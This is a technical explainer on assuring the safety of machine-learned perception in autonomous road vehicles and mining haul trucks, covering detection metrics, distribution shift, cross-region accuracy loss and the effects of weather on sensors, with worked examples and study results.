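# Safety assurance for machine-learned perception in autonomous vehicles and mining machinery

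## What learned perception does and why it is hard to assure

Automated vehicles steer and brake based on sensor data about their surroundings. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce only numbers, such as pixel values, ranges and echo strengths. Learned perception uses a neural network to detect objects, find free space or make driving decisions from these numbers. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose parameters developers fit to recorded examples. On roads, learned perception is part of an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without human supervision. In mines, it is increasingly part of autonomous haulage systems, which consist of driverless haul trucks and the site maps, radio network and control room that direct them.

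Safety assurance means showing that an autonomous vehicle or mining machine is acceptably safe, using evidence that an outsider can check. Learned perception makes this difficult because a neural network can perform well on its developers' data but fail on a road or in a mine pit unlike those in the data.

Thousands of these machines were in commercial service by late 2026. In November, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls that each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In mining, Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th autonomous ultra-class truck, with a 290-tonne payload, at Nevada Gold Mines in April 2026. According to the Canadian Mining Journal,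 its customers' driverless trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes since 2008. These are all company figures, though the Waymo vehicle count comes from filings with a federal regulator.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a person steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A car with the classical design responds through a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) traces from sensors to actuators.

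In the first step, sensing, the camera records a pedestrian as a patch of pixels, the lidar as a cluster of returns at body height, and the radar as an echo with a measured speed. Waymo describes the sensors as complementary: lidar supplies three-dimensional geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and penetrates the rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera. A car with only cameras, such as a Tesla robotaxi, has to infer the distance to the pedestrian from the images.

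A detection network then converts each frame into a list of objects, each with a box, a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software discards entries that score below a threshold. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically passes on only the box and the label, without the context of the scene. For instance, the list omits the fact that the woman is looking at her phone, even though this is visible in the frame.

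A single frame does not directly record her motion, so a tracker matches boxes from frame to frame to estimate her speed and heading. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they treat an object as real, which filters out momentary errors but adds delay. At ten frames per second, three more frames take 0.3 seconds, during which the car travels about 4 metres. The tracker also has to keep her in the scene when a parked van hides her. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, one of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which the car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Either a tracker that dropped the officer or a planner that did not retain the instruction could produce that outcome.

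The prediction module then forecasts where the pedestrian may be over the next several seconds. She may keep crossing, stop, or turn back, and a useful forecast includes more than one of these possibilities. The planner chooses a path and speed that avoid her likely positions, and the control software turns the plan into brake pressure. At a firm deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 16 metres to stop. That leaves 24 of the original 40 metres, or roughly 1.7 seconds, for everything that happens before the brakes take effect. If the detector first reports her at 15 metres, braking alone can no longer prevent the collision, however good the later modules are. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which can lead to a wrong path and then a crash.

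### One network from sensors to path

The alternative is to train a single network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or the steering and braking commands. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 research vehicle steered by a network with 29 hidden units that took input from a camera and a laser range finder. Tesla brought the approach to a mass-market product in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, that version replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with one network that turns camera input into control commands. Developers commonly train such systems first to imitate human drivers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and smooth behaviour, with extra attention to rare situations.

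Here the network need not list the pedestrian as an object. If the planned path does not slow the vehicle for her, an engineer cannot readily tell whether the network failed to detect her, misjudged her speed or gave her too little weight relative to the traffic behind.

There are good reasons to accept that loss. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the interfaces between separate modules are brittle and that a planner working from a simplified list lacks information the sensors captured. They also warn that "end-to-end" has taken on too many meanings. Many current end-to-end systems still detect objects or map occupied space internally, but they count as end-to-end because developers train all the parts together towards the final driving behaviour.

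Waymo's design sits in between. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and richer learned features, a vision-language model for unusual scenes, and a decoder that predicts other road users and generates the car's trajectory. During training, error signals flow back through all of these components. The design helps with assurance because engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the encoder's output includes it, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out. They can't run that test on a single undivided network because it has no separate encoder output.

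Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. The company calls this layer independent, but that is open to question because, by its own description, the layer is also AI-based and the decoder that proposes the trajectory also generates signals for validating it. If the encoder misses a pedestrian, the check could miss the pedestrian too. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that even the best models hallucinate and that a vehicle in traffic has no refresh button. Waymo has a commercial interest in making this case, since its rivals favour single networks, but the argument about testability holds regardless of who makes it.

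### Errors, operating limits and the safety case

A false negative is a real object or hazard that the perception system fails to report. A false positive is a reported object that is not there. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so a car detects more pedestrians but also brakes for more shadows, which raises the risk of being hit from behind. In a mine, a false positive may stop a loaded truck on a ramp, along with the trucks behind it.

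Benchmarks usually combine both errors in a score called average precision (AP). A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by more than a set amount. The evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and goes down the ranking, computing at each step the precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) and the recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. For example, suppose there are four pedestrians and five detections, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 when the first, second and third pedestrians are found, and the missed fourth pedestrian contributes 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. The exact calculation varies between benchmarks.

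That sum does not include the missed pedestrian's position, so the score would be the same whether she was on the far pavement or directly in front of the bumper. Guan and colleagues make the general point that detection metrics may relate only weakly to planning. A high AP is therefore some evidence that the detector is capable but little evidence that the vehicle is safe.

A perception system can miss an object without having a fault such as a cracked lens or a loose cable. Engineers have long-established methods for finding faults and designing around them. When nothing is broken but the system as designed cannot handle the situation, the resulting hazard is called a functional insufficiency. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, concerns the danger of driving at speed in a freeway construction zone and lists the fifth-generation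 automated driving system itself as the component.

No system can handle everything, so developers state the roads or site, weather, light, speed and traffic for which they have designed it. These conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD). A vehicle that leaves its ODD, or otherwise cannot continue safely, should enter a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a controlled stop. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use within its ODD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes how developers derive requirements for each learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, from the ways it could contribute to a hazard. They must then show that the component meets those requirements, and keep the safety case valid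 for as long as the system runs.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not suffice

Conventional safety software begins with a written requirement, for example that a warning lamp must light within 100 milliseconds if brake pressure falls below a given value. Engineers can identify the lines of code that implement the requirement, review them, test every branch, and correct the code if a test fails. Hodge and colleagues observe that this approach depends on having most of the safety knowledge in advance.

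"Report every person within 80 metres" is an easy requirement to state, but it does not define a person in terms of pixels and laser returns, and no known definition of that kind would work. Developers instead collect images, have annotators draw boxes around the people in them, and adjust the network until its boxes agree with theirs. Hodge and colleagues therefore treat the training data as an encoding of the requirements. They ask that the data cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), contain nothing from outside it, be free of distortion from collection or processing, and have a suitable balance between kinds of object. If the data include nobody in a wheelchair and nobody carrying a sheet of plywood, the requirements have a gap that is not written down anywhere, and a reviewer has to think of the missing case before looking for it.

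Inspecting the finished network does not help much either. It has a very large number of parameters, and an engineer cannot pick out the few used to recognise wheelchair users and check them like lines of code. Engineers usually fix errors by adding examples and retraining the network. This changes parameters throughout the network and may worsen results on cases it handled before, so test evidence for the old version does not automatically carry over to the new one.

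Then there is the error rate, which does not belong to the network alone. Imagine a detector that misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night. On a test set in which nine-tenths of the pedestrians appear in daylight, it misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. In a fleet that works only at night the identical network misses 10%. In general,

miss rate = Σ P(condition) × P(miss | condition),

where the sum runs over all the conditions the vehicle meets. The developer controls the second factor to some extent. The first depends on where and when somebody runs the vehicle, and a test result quoted without its mix of conditions says little about any other mix.

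A perception network can misread what it sees even when the vehicle stays inside the ODD, because the ODD is a written description that the network only approximates. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training set may contain so few pictures of the sign that the network never learns it. The network may also fail to learn a European sign that is well represented in the data, because of choices made in training.

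### Three kinds of distribution shift

Developers often assume that training, test and operating data all come from the same statistical distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions in the training or test data and those the system meets in use. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three pure forms of shift by which probabilities change, where x is the sensor input and y is the correct label. The mine examples below are illustrations that follow the same pattern.

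In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the correct label for a given input, stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the road example of a vision network trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when pedestrians appear with much lower contrast but should still be labelled as pedestrians. A detector trained in a red iron-ore pit would face the same problem in a coal mine, where dark machines stand against dark ground. Hodge and colleagues also list blurred cameras and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate as causes, so a vehicle's inputs can drift away from its training data even if it stays on the same route.

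A label shift changes how often each kind of object occurs, p(y), while each kind looks the same as before. This can cause errors because a network learns the frequencies in its training data along with the appearances. Suppose a cyclist at dusk is twice as likely as a roadside post to appear as a blurred upright shape, and posts outnumbered cyclists twenty to one in training. The odds that such a shape is a cyclist are then 2 to 20, a probability of about 9%, and a well-fitted network will classify it as a post. In a city with as many cyclists as posts, the correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%, but the network still gives 9%. The same problem could occur at a mine during a maintenance shutdown, when people on foot fill areas where the training data showed almost nothing but trucks. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the extreme case, a class of object that was absent from training.

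In a concept shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays the same, but what they mean, p(y|x), changes. A yellow line on an American road separates opposing traffic. In German roadworks, yellow lines mark temporary lanes and override the white ones. Mines set many of their own conventions, so a low earth mound might divide two directions of travel at one site and close the road at another.

Each kind of shift needs a different response. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data while the system is running, has the best chance of catching covariate shift, where the images themselves look different. A developer can correct for label shift by reweighting the network's scores, without retraining, if the new object frequencies are known and the objects look the same as before. An input monitor cannot detect concept shift, because the mound looks just as it did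 at the previous mine. Somebody has to know that the local rule is different and supply new labels or a new rule. A vehicle that moves to another country or another pit may well encounter all three shifts at once.

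## Why accuracy falls when a system moves to another region

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how much accuracy a lidar-based detector loses when it moves to another country. They converted five public driving datasets to a common format, trained the same detector separately on each, and tested every version on all five. Newer detectors have since replaced the ones they used, but the study identified a cause of the lost accuracy that earlier work on adaptation had rarely discussed.

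| Dataset | Where recorded | Lidar | Average car: length × width × height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | one 64-beam | 3.89 × 1.62 × 1.53 |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | two stacked 32-beam | 4.51 × 1.96 × 1.69 |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | one 32-beam | 4.64 × 1.96 × 1.73 |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | one 40- or 64-beam, two 40-beam | 4.73 × 1.91 × 1.71 |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | one 64-beam, four 200-beam | 4.80 × 2.11 × 1.79 |

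The main detector, PointRCNN, uses only lidar points. One network computes features for each point and proposes boxes where the points resemble a car, and a second network refines each box. The predicted and true boxes must overlap by at least 0.7, measured as their shared volume divided by the total volume they cover. "Easy" cars are unobstructed and within 30 metres.

On easy cars in the Waymo data, the Waymo-trained detector reached an AP of 85.3%. The same detector trained on KITTI reached 11.9%.

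### Right place, wrong size

The German-trained detector found many of the cars but drew their boxes wrongly, so it scored only 11.9%. Wang and colleagues first showed this problem in the other direction, by testing all five versions on German data and gradually relaxing the overlap requirement. Once the required overlap was below about 0.4, the detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the German one.

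The stricter test is so hard to pass because of the difference in average car size shown in the table. A box with the average KITTI dimensions has a volume of 9.6 cubic metres, and one with the average Waymo dimensions has 18.1. Even if the smaller box sits entirely inside the larger one, the overlap is 9.6 / 18.1, or 0.53, which fails the test. Correcting each detected car to its true size, without changing its position or heading, raised the German-trained detector's score on Waymo data from 11.9% to 77.1%.

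A lidar measures only the near side of a car, so the network has to estimate the far side from the cars in its training data. When the vehicle is following a pickup, the estimated distance to the pickup's rear bumper may be about right. But the network's bounding box ends almost a metre short of the pickup's front, so a planner that relies on the box might pull back in too early after overtaking.

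The correction needs only the average car size in the new region:

1. Subtract the average German dimensions from the target region's. For Waymo's data the differences are 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height.
2. Add these differences to every labelled car box in the German scenes.
3. Stretch the lidar points inside each box to fit, and put them back in the scene.
4. Continue training the detector on the altered scenes.

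This raised the score on easy Waymo cars by 41.4 points, to 53.3%, without any labelled American scenes. Adding the differences directly to the detector's output boxes reached only 16.2% on Waymo and lowered the score on Argoverse from 27.7% to 9.0%. The detector already enlarges its boxes somewhat when the points show a bigger car, so the fixed addition can overshoot.

The Waymo figure probably overstates the effect of geography. Waymo labels all kinds of vehicle as cars, which raises the average car size and lowers the score of a detector that learned to keep trucks separate. Lyft's data separate cars from trucks, and on those data the German-trained detector scored 51.8%, compared with 87.3% for the local one. This loss of 35.5 points is about half the loss on Waymo.

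### Streets that training and test data share

Accuracy can also fall on an unfamiliar street in a familiar city. Benchmarks don't measure this loss when their training and test drives use the same streets. NAVSIMv1, the usual benchmark for end-to-end driving, contains recorded scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of NAVSIMv1's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

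They split the data again by assigning whole districts to training, validation or testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained each of four planners twice, once on the original split and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had trained on those scenes, but the original training data often included other drives through the same places. The benchmark scores each plan from 0 to 100 on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort.

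| Planner | Original division | Separate districts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive (camera and lidar) | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser (camera) | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR (camera) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no view of the road) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP receives only the vehicle's own state and past path, so it cannot recognise a street. Its 1.5-point drop indicates how much differences between the two training sets, besides the streets they cover, might matter.

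Stronger evidence comes from where the losses occurred. The scores of DiffusionDrive's two versions differed by 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Most of the loss came from complete failures. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

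Poh and colleagues also found that planners trained on the original division predicted road layouts that no camera could see. DiffusionDrive's road map was almost as accurate on hidden ground as on visible ground (an overlap of 0.654 against 0.659). The planner uses only the current frame, so it had probably memorised the layout during training.

Poh and colleagues describe a contrary result from Löwens and colleagues, who removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data in 2026 and found no drop in performance on a harder benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh's group repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point elsewhere. Because the planners and the tests differ, it is unclear whether memorised streets also help on re-rendered scenes.

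Some of this familiarity helps a robotaxi that will serve only streets it has already driven, at least until roadworks change the layout. But it doesn't indicate how well the system will perform in the next district. In a mine, haul roads move as the pit advances, so a memorised layout could soon be wrong.

### Between Boston and Singapore

The nuScenes dataset covers Boston and Singapore, so researchers can change the city while keeping the same type of sensors. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained three systems on Singapore data alone and tested them on Boston data. For comparison, it trained the same systems on data from both cities.

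| Task | Trained on both cities | Trained on Singapore only |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, AP averaged over classes | 16.5 | 10.2 |
| Map of the surroundings, overlap score | 76.0 | 43.5 |
| Planned path, average error | 0.87 m | 1.05 m |
| Planned path, collision rate | 0.37% | 0.44% |

The Singapore-only systems also had less than half the training data, 12,435 samples out of 28,130. That probably explains only a small part of the loss in detection, because when Qian and colleagues halved the real training data for their own improved version, its detection score fell by 0.6 points.

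Overlap between training and test streets may matter more, particularly for the map. Earlier work cited by Poh and colleagues found an overlap of about 85% between training and test locations in the standard nuScenes split. If the Boston test scenes follow that split, the systems trained on both cities were trained on many of the test streets, and 76.0 is too favourable a reference figure.

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner, only on data from Boston and tested it in three Singapore districts. Its average distance from the recorded path was 0.61 metres in Boston, 1.06 in One-North, 1.08 in Queenstown and 1.32 in Holland Village. The collision rate was 0.01% in Boston and between 0.10% and 0.51% in Singapore.

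Poh and colleagues also tested SparseDrive, using training data from both cities but no streets shared between training and testing. Its path error rose from 0.61 to 0.76 metres. Error therefore seems to rise less on new streets than in a new city, although the training sets differ. The collision rates do not fit this pattern, because Poh's group measured 0.79% on new streets in familiar cities, higher than Fang's group found in any Singapore district. Collisions are rare in these tests and the set-ups differ, so the two studies' collision rates are hard to compare reliably.

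All of these systems start from camera images, so their results combine perception errors with decision errors. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, removed perception errors by giving a driving policy the positions of nearby vehicles and road edges directly. The policy, which had learned to imitate human drivers in Boston, reached its goal in only 42% of scenarios in simulated Singapore traffic, and even perfect detection would not have prevented those failures.

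### Separating the causes

**Object sizes and types.** Differences in car size are the best-documented cause of lost accuracy in lidar detectors. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that pedestrians differ much less in size between datasets, so correcting for size should improve pedestrian detection less. If the training data contain no examples of an object type, such as a three-wheeled taxi, the network has no suitable class or size for it.

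None of the experiments above isolates the effect of local signs and markings, such as the yellow lines in German roadworks. A lidar car detector does not use road markings, and the planning scores combine many kinds of error. A developer therefore needs to test each local sign and marking separately.

**Road layout.** The results on shared streets show that layout affects accuracy even within a city. In another country, junctions and lane arrangements may follow patterns that were rare or absent in the training data.

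**Driving customs.** People drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in Boston. Mirroring a map of Boston would produce left-hand traffic but keep Boston's junction layouts, so it would capture only part of the difference. Maps also don't show informal habits, such as how small a gap drivers will pull into.

Lidar sensors on different vehicles record very different numbers of points on an object. Cars in Waymo's data have about ten times as many points as cars in nuScenes. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that point density matters more when a detector is used than when it is trained. Their PointRCNN detector, trained on sparse nuScenes data, scored 73.4% in bird's-eye view on easy nuScenes cars but 89.0% on easy cars in Lyft's denser data. PointRCNN also resamples its input to a fixed number of points, which hides some of the difference between sensors. A second detector, PIXOR, doesn't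 resample and often lost more accuracy when moved to another dataset.

**Mounting height.** The five datasets differ in lidar model, beam count and position, so the 2020 experiment cannot isolate the effect of mounting height. If a lidar's lowest beam points 18 degrees below horizontal, as in Waymo's data, and the lidar is mounted 2 metres up on a car, the beam meets flat ground about 6 metres away. At 5 metres up on a haul truck, the beam meets the ground about 15 metres away and passes over the head of a 1.8-metre person standing closer than about 10 metres. Software can convert the measurements to a common height, but it cannot recover surfaces that no beam reached. Lower sensors can cover the gap, but the network then also needs training data from those positions.

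### Estimating the error rate in a new region

If a developer knows how conditions differ, it can reweight its existing test results to estimate the error rate elsewhere:

target risk = average over source data of [ loss(x) × p_target(x) / p_source(x) ]

Here x is a case, loss(x) measures the system's error on it (for example, 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection), and the fraction is how many times as common the case is in the new region as in the source region. The source average already weights each case by p_source(x), so multiplying by the fraction replaces that frequency with the new region's. The formula does not cover concept shift, where the correct answer for a given input changes.

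A test set might contain 900 compact cars and 100 pickups. If the detector misses 2% of the compacts and 20% of the pickups, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. Suppose 40% of vehicles in the new region are compacts and 60% are pickups. To match this mix, each compact in the test set gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, and each pickup gets 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The estimated miss rate becomes 0.9 × 0.44 × 2% + 0.1 × 6 × 20% = 12.8%.

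The accuracy estimate becomes unreliable when the test set has few examples of a vehicle type that is common in the new region. If pickups made up 60% of the new region's traffic but the test set held only two, each would count for 30% of the estimate, and a single miss would change it by 30 percentage points.

Reweighting fails when the source data contain no examples of a vehicle type found in the new region. Suppose the new region has 35% compacts, 60% pickups and 5% three-wheeled taxis, and the test set contains no taxis. Their weight would be 0.05 / 0, which is undefined. In practice, the calculation averages only over cases in the source data, so it omits the taxis and gives a miss rate of 0.35 × 2% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.7%. The true rate could be between 12.7%, if the detector finds every taxi, and 17.7%, if it finds none. The source data cannot narrow that range. An accident record from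 one city has a similar gap when it is applied to another.

The German and American cars come close to this situation. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict a car's dataset from its height, width and length alone, and it distinguished KITTI's cars from the others with high confidence. KITTI therefore has few cars of American size to reweight. The size correction avoids this problem by stretching German cars to American dimensions to create new examples.

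### What each remedy recovered

The table compares remedies by the share of lost performance each one restored. The tasks and measures differ, so it is not a strict ranking. For test-time adaptation, the loss is measured against SparseDrive's score in Boston, where it was trained.

| Remedy | Needed from the new region | Measure | Before | After | Reference | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
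| Size correction | average car dimensions | AP, easy cars | 11.9% | 53.3% | 85.3% | 56% |
| Local fine-tuning | ten labelled scenes | AP, easy cars | 11.9% | 70.9% | 85.3% | 80% |
| Synthetic images | unlabelled video | detection AP | 10.2 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 46% |
| Synthetic images | unlabelled video | map overlap score | 43.5 | 50.8 | 76.0 | 23% |
| Test-time adaptation | unlabelled input during driving | path error | 1.06–1.32 m | 0.90–1.25 m | 0.61 m | 10–36% |
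| Self-play | lane map, speed limits, traffic density | goals reached | 42% | over 90% | none | not applicable |

Where a comparison is possible, local data work best. Ten labelled scenes closed more of the gap than the size correction did, presumably because they also contain information about the local sensor and surroundings. The benefit shrinks with distance. For cars 50 to 70 metres away in the Waymo dataset, the same ten scenes raised the score from 12.0% to 24.3%, closing 42% of the gap to the local detector's 41.1%. Ten scenes are also unlikely to contain the region's rare objects.

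Qian and colleagues generate synthetic images by keeping the lanes and objects of a Singapore scene and redrawing it in the visual style of Boston. The original labels still apply, so nobody has to annotate Boston footage. The layout is still Singapore's, which plausibly explains why the map score recovered least. Part of the benefit did not depend on the Boston style, since images generated in Singapore's style also raised the detection score from 10.2 to 11.2. In planning, the method cut the collision rate to 0.350%, but an image-based augmentation baseline did almost as well, at 0.353%. Synthetic data can also do harm, as when an older generator, Panacea, raised the collision rate from 0.442% to 0.555%.

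Self-play can adapt driving decisions to a new city. NOMAD, a method by Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, builds a simulator from the new city's lane map and fills it with vehicles that all run copies of the same policy. Each copy earns a point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or leaving the road. A further penalty keeps the policy close to the human-like driving it learned in Boston. The policy trained on 25,600 generated scenarios without any recordings of Singapore drivers. Its driving still came to resemble theirs more closely, and its realism score rose from 0.679 to about 0.765.

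That is strong evidence that much of the difference between the two cities comes from the map. It does not show that a complete vehicle would succeed, because the policy was given object positions that a real perception system would have to estimate. The other simulated drivers were also copies of the policy, so it had no practice with local drivers who behave differently.

Test-time adaptation changes the network while the vehicle drives. The method of Fang and colleagues makes small updates intended to make the object scores more decisive and to bring the planner's earlier prediction of the vehicle's position closer to where the vehicle went. It adjusts only 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million parameters and rejects any update that does not improve the position match. The method closed 36% of the gap in path error in One-North but only 10% in Holland Village, where the error had been largest.

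Those gains may not carry over to a driverless vehicle. In the Singapore recordings the planner did not control the car, so each update compared the planner's output with the path of a person driving competently on local roads. A driverless vehicle would compare its plans with the motion those plans had produced, and the two could agree even when the planner was consistently wrong. Fang and colleagues let five adapted planners control a simulated vehicle on ten routes, and all five improved, but the test used images with added noise rather than a new city. Object scores can also become more decisive and still be wrong, and a network that changes in use is harder to approve.

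## How rain, fog, snow, darkness and dust hide objects

A vehicle that stays on familiar streets or in one pit still has to work in fog, rain and darkness. Bad weather harms learned perception by changing how objects look, which is a covariate shift. Developers can reduce this harm by training on bad-weather data. Bad weather can also block the signal from a person or a rock before it reaches the sensor, and training cannot restore information that the sensor never recorded.

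### What weather does to each sensor

A camera needs contrast between an object and its background. Fog droplets scatter some of the light reflected by a pedestrian away from the lens and scatter daylight into it, so the pedestrian fades into grey. The fraction of contrast that remains is exp(−αr), where r is the distance and α is the attenuation coefficient, which increases with the thickness of the fog. Rain adds streaks to the image, a drop on the lens smears part of it, and mud on the lens blocks part of it. In darkness, the camera collects so little light from an object beyond the reach of the headlights that electronic noise can hide it.

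Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness does not affect it, but its pulses have to cross the fog twice:

received power ∝ reflectivity × exp(−2αr) / r²

The exponential accounts for the light lost to scattering and absorption on the way out and back, and the r² accounts for the weakening with distance, which happens even in clear air. Suppose visibility is 50 metres, meaning that contrast falls to 5% at that distance. Then exp(−50α) = 0.05, and α is about 0.06 per metre. If the fog weakens laser light as much as visible light, the fraction that survives the trip to an object 50 metres away and back is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%, before the loss from distance. At 25 metres, 5% survives. Including the loss from distance, the echo from 25 metres is 80 times as strong as the echo from 50 metres, whereas in clear air it would be only 4 times as strong. Dark clothing has low reflectivity,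 so a person wearing it disappears sooner than a white van.

Rain usually blocks less light than dense fog, but a wet road can reflect laser pulses away from the lidar like a mirror, so the lidar may not detect the road surface. Drops or mud on the sensor's cover weaken every pulse that passes through them. Standing water on the road is a separate hazard, and Waymo has recalled its robotaxis because of it.

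Automotive radar commonly uses a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Fog droplets and dust grains are much smaller than that and barely disturb the waves. Raindrops and wet snowflakes are large enough to scatter the waves, and a layer of water or slush over the antenna absorbs them. Radar also has coarse angular resolution. At a distance of 50 metres, a radar with a resolution of 1 degree cannot distinguish objects side by side that are less than about 0.9 metres apart, so a person standing beside a parked truck may merge with it. Walls and guard rails add unwanted echoes, including ghost objects created by waves that bounced more than once.

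### Fog echoes stronger than the car's

Droplets just ahead of a lidar return echoes, and a typical lidar reports only the two or three strongest echoes for each beam. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) measured in *Fog-FWL* how often a car's echo is still among those reported. They parked one to three cars 10 to 20 metres from an experimental lidar, blew machine-made fog into the gap, and recorded the whole returning signal before the sensor extracted individual echoes.

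In the lightest fog, the car's echo was among the three strongest for 87.1% of the beams aimed at a car. In the densest fog, where echoes from the cars kept less than 40% of their clear-air strength, that share fell to 34.9%, and the car's echo was the strongest for only 11.6% of beams. By the formula above, uniform fog with 50 metres of visibility would weaken an echo to 40% of its clear-air strength at only 8 metres.

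These are shares of beams, so a detector would not necessarily miss two cars in three, because a network may recognise a car from a third of its points. Ikeda and colleagues have not yet published detection results, and they used artificial fog and nearby cars. Still, software that starts from the usual list of points cannot recover an echo that the lidar has already discarded. Ikeda's group therefore proposes giving networks the full signal, and has prepared 12,000 simulated frames for training and 7,527 real ones for testing. The only earlier real recordings of this kind in fog amounted to 13 frames.

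### Why detection scores can rise in heavy snow

Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that the average precision of all five lidar detectors they tested rose with snowfall in real data, whereas simulations of falling snow had led researchers to expect detection to get steadily worse. They took detectors trained on clear-weather German scenes and tested them on 30,104 labelled cars from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, where snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the points in a scan.

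Falling snow did reduce AP, which improved by an average of 6.72% when Yang and Bos filtered out the snowflakes. Even after filtering, AP was higher in the heavy-snow scans than in the light-snow ones. The cars in heavy snow had more lidar points on them (the correlation between snowfall and points per car was 0.82), although they were not significantly closer. Settled snow makes a car bigger and scatters laser light in all directions, including back to the sensor, whereas glossy paint deflects much of it away. The same pattern appeared in a Canadian dataset recorded with a different lidar, although filtering brought almost no gain there.

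The result covers only cars. Pedestrians do not stand still long enough to collect a thick layer of snow, and Yang and Bos leave them for later work. If a developer reports only that AP held up in heavy snow, that result could therefore come from snow-covered parked cars and provide no evidence about detecting pedestrians.

### Radar trained in fair weather

In *Exploring Domain Shift on Radar-Based 3D Object Detection Amidst Diverse Environmental Conditions*, Zhang, Abdulatif and colleagues (2024) tested whether radar's physical robustness carries over to a network that interprets radar data. They used K-Radar, a South Korean dataset with seven kinds of weather, and put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. They trained one version of each detector on normal weather only and another on all seven kinds, using the same number of frames for both. The table gives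 the average precision (AP) of one detector, RTNH, for saloon cars.

| Test weather | Trained in normal weather | Trained in all weather |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31.9 | 32.3 |
| Overcast | 30.2 | 32.3 |
| Fog | 53.2 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 23.4 | 40.6 |
| Sleet | 21.0 | 53.9 |
| Light snow | 17.8 | 81.7 |
| Heavy snow | 0.0 | 17.8 |

Each row comes from different roads and traffic, so scores can be compared fairly only within a row. These differences explain why the all-weather detector scores higher in light snow than in normal weather. In light snow, training on all weather recovered nearly all of the lost performance, so the radar signal still contained the information needed to detect the cars, but the fair-weather network had not been trained to use it. In heavy snow, even the all-weather network reached only 17.8, which suggests that much of the signal was gone. Zhang and colleagues found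 that the radar received much less power in snow, and they suspect that ice or snow on the sensor was the cause.

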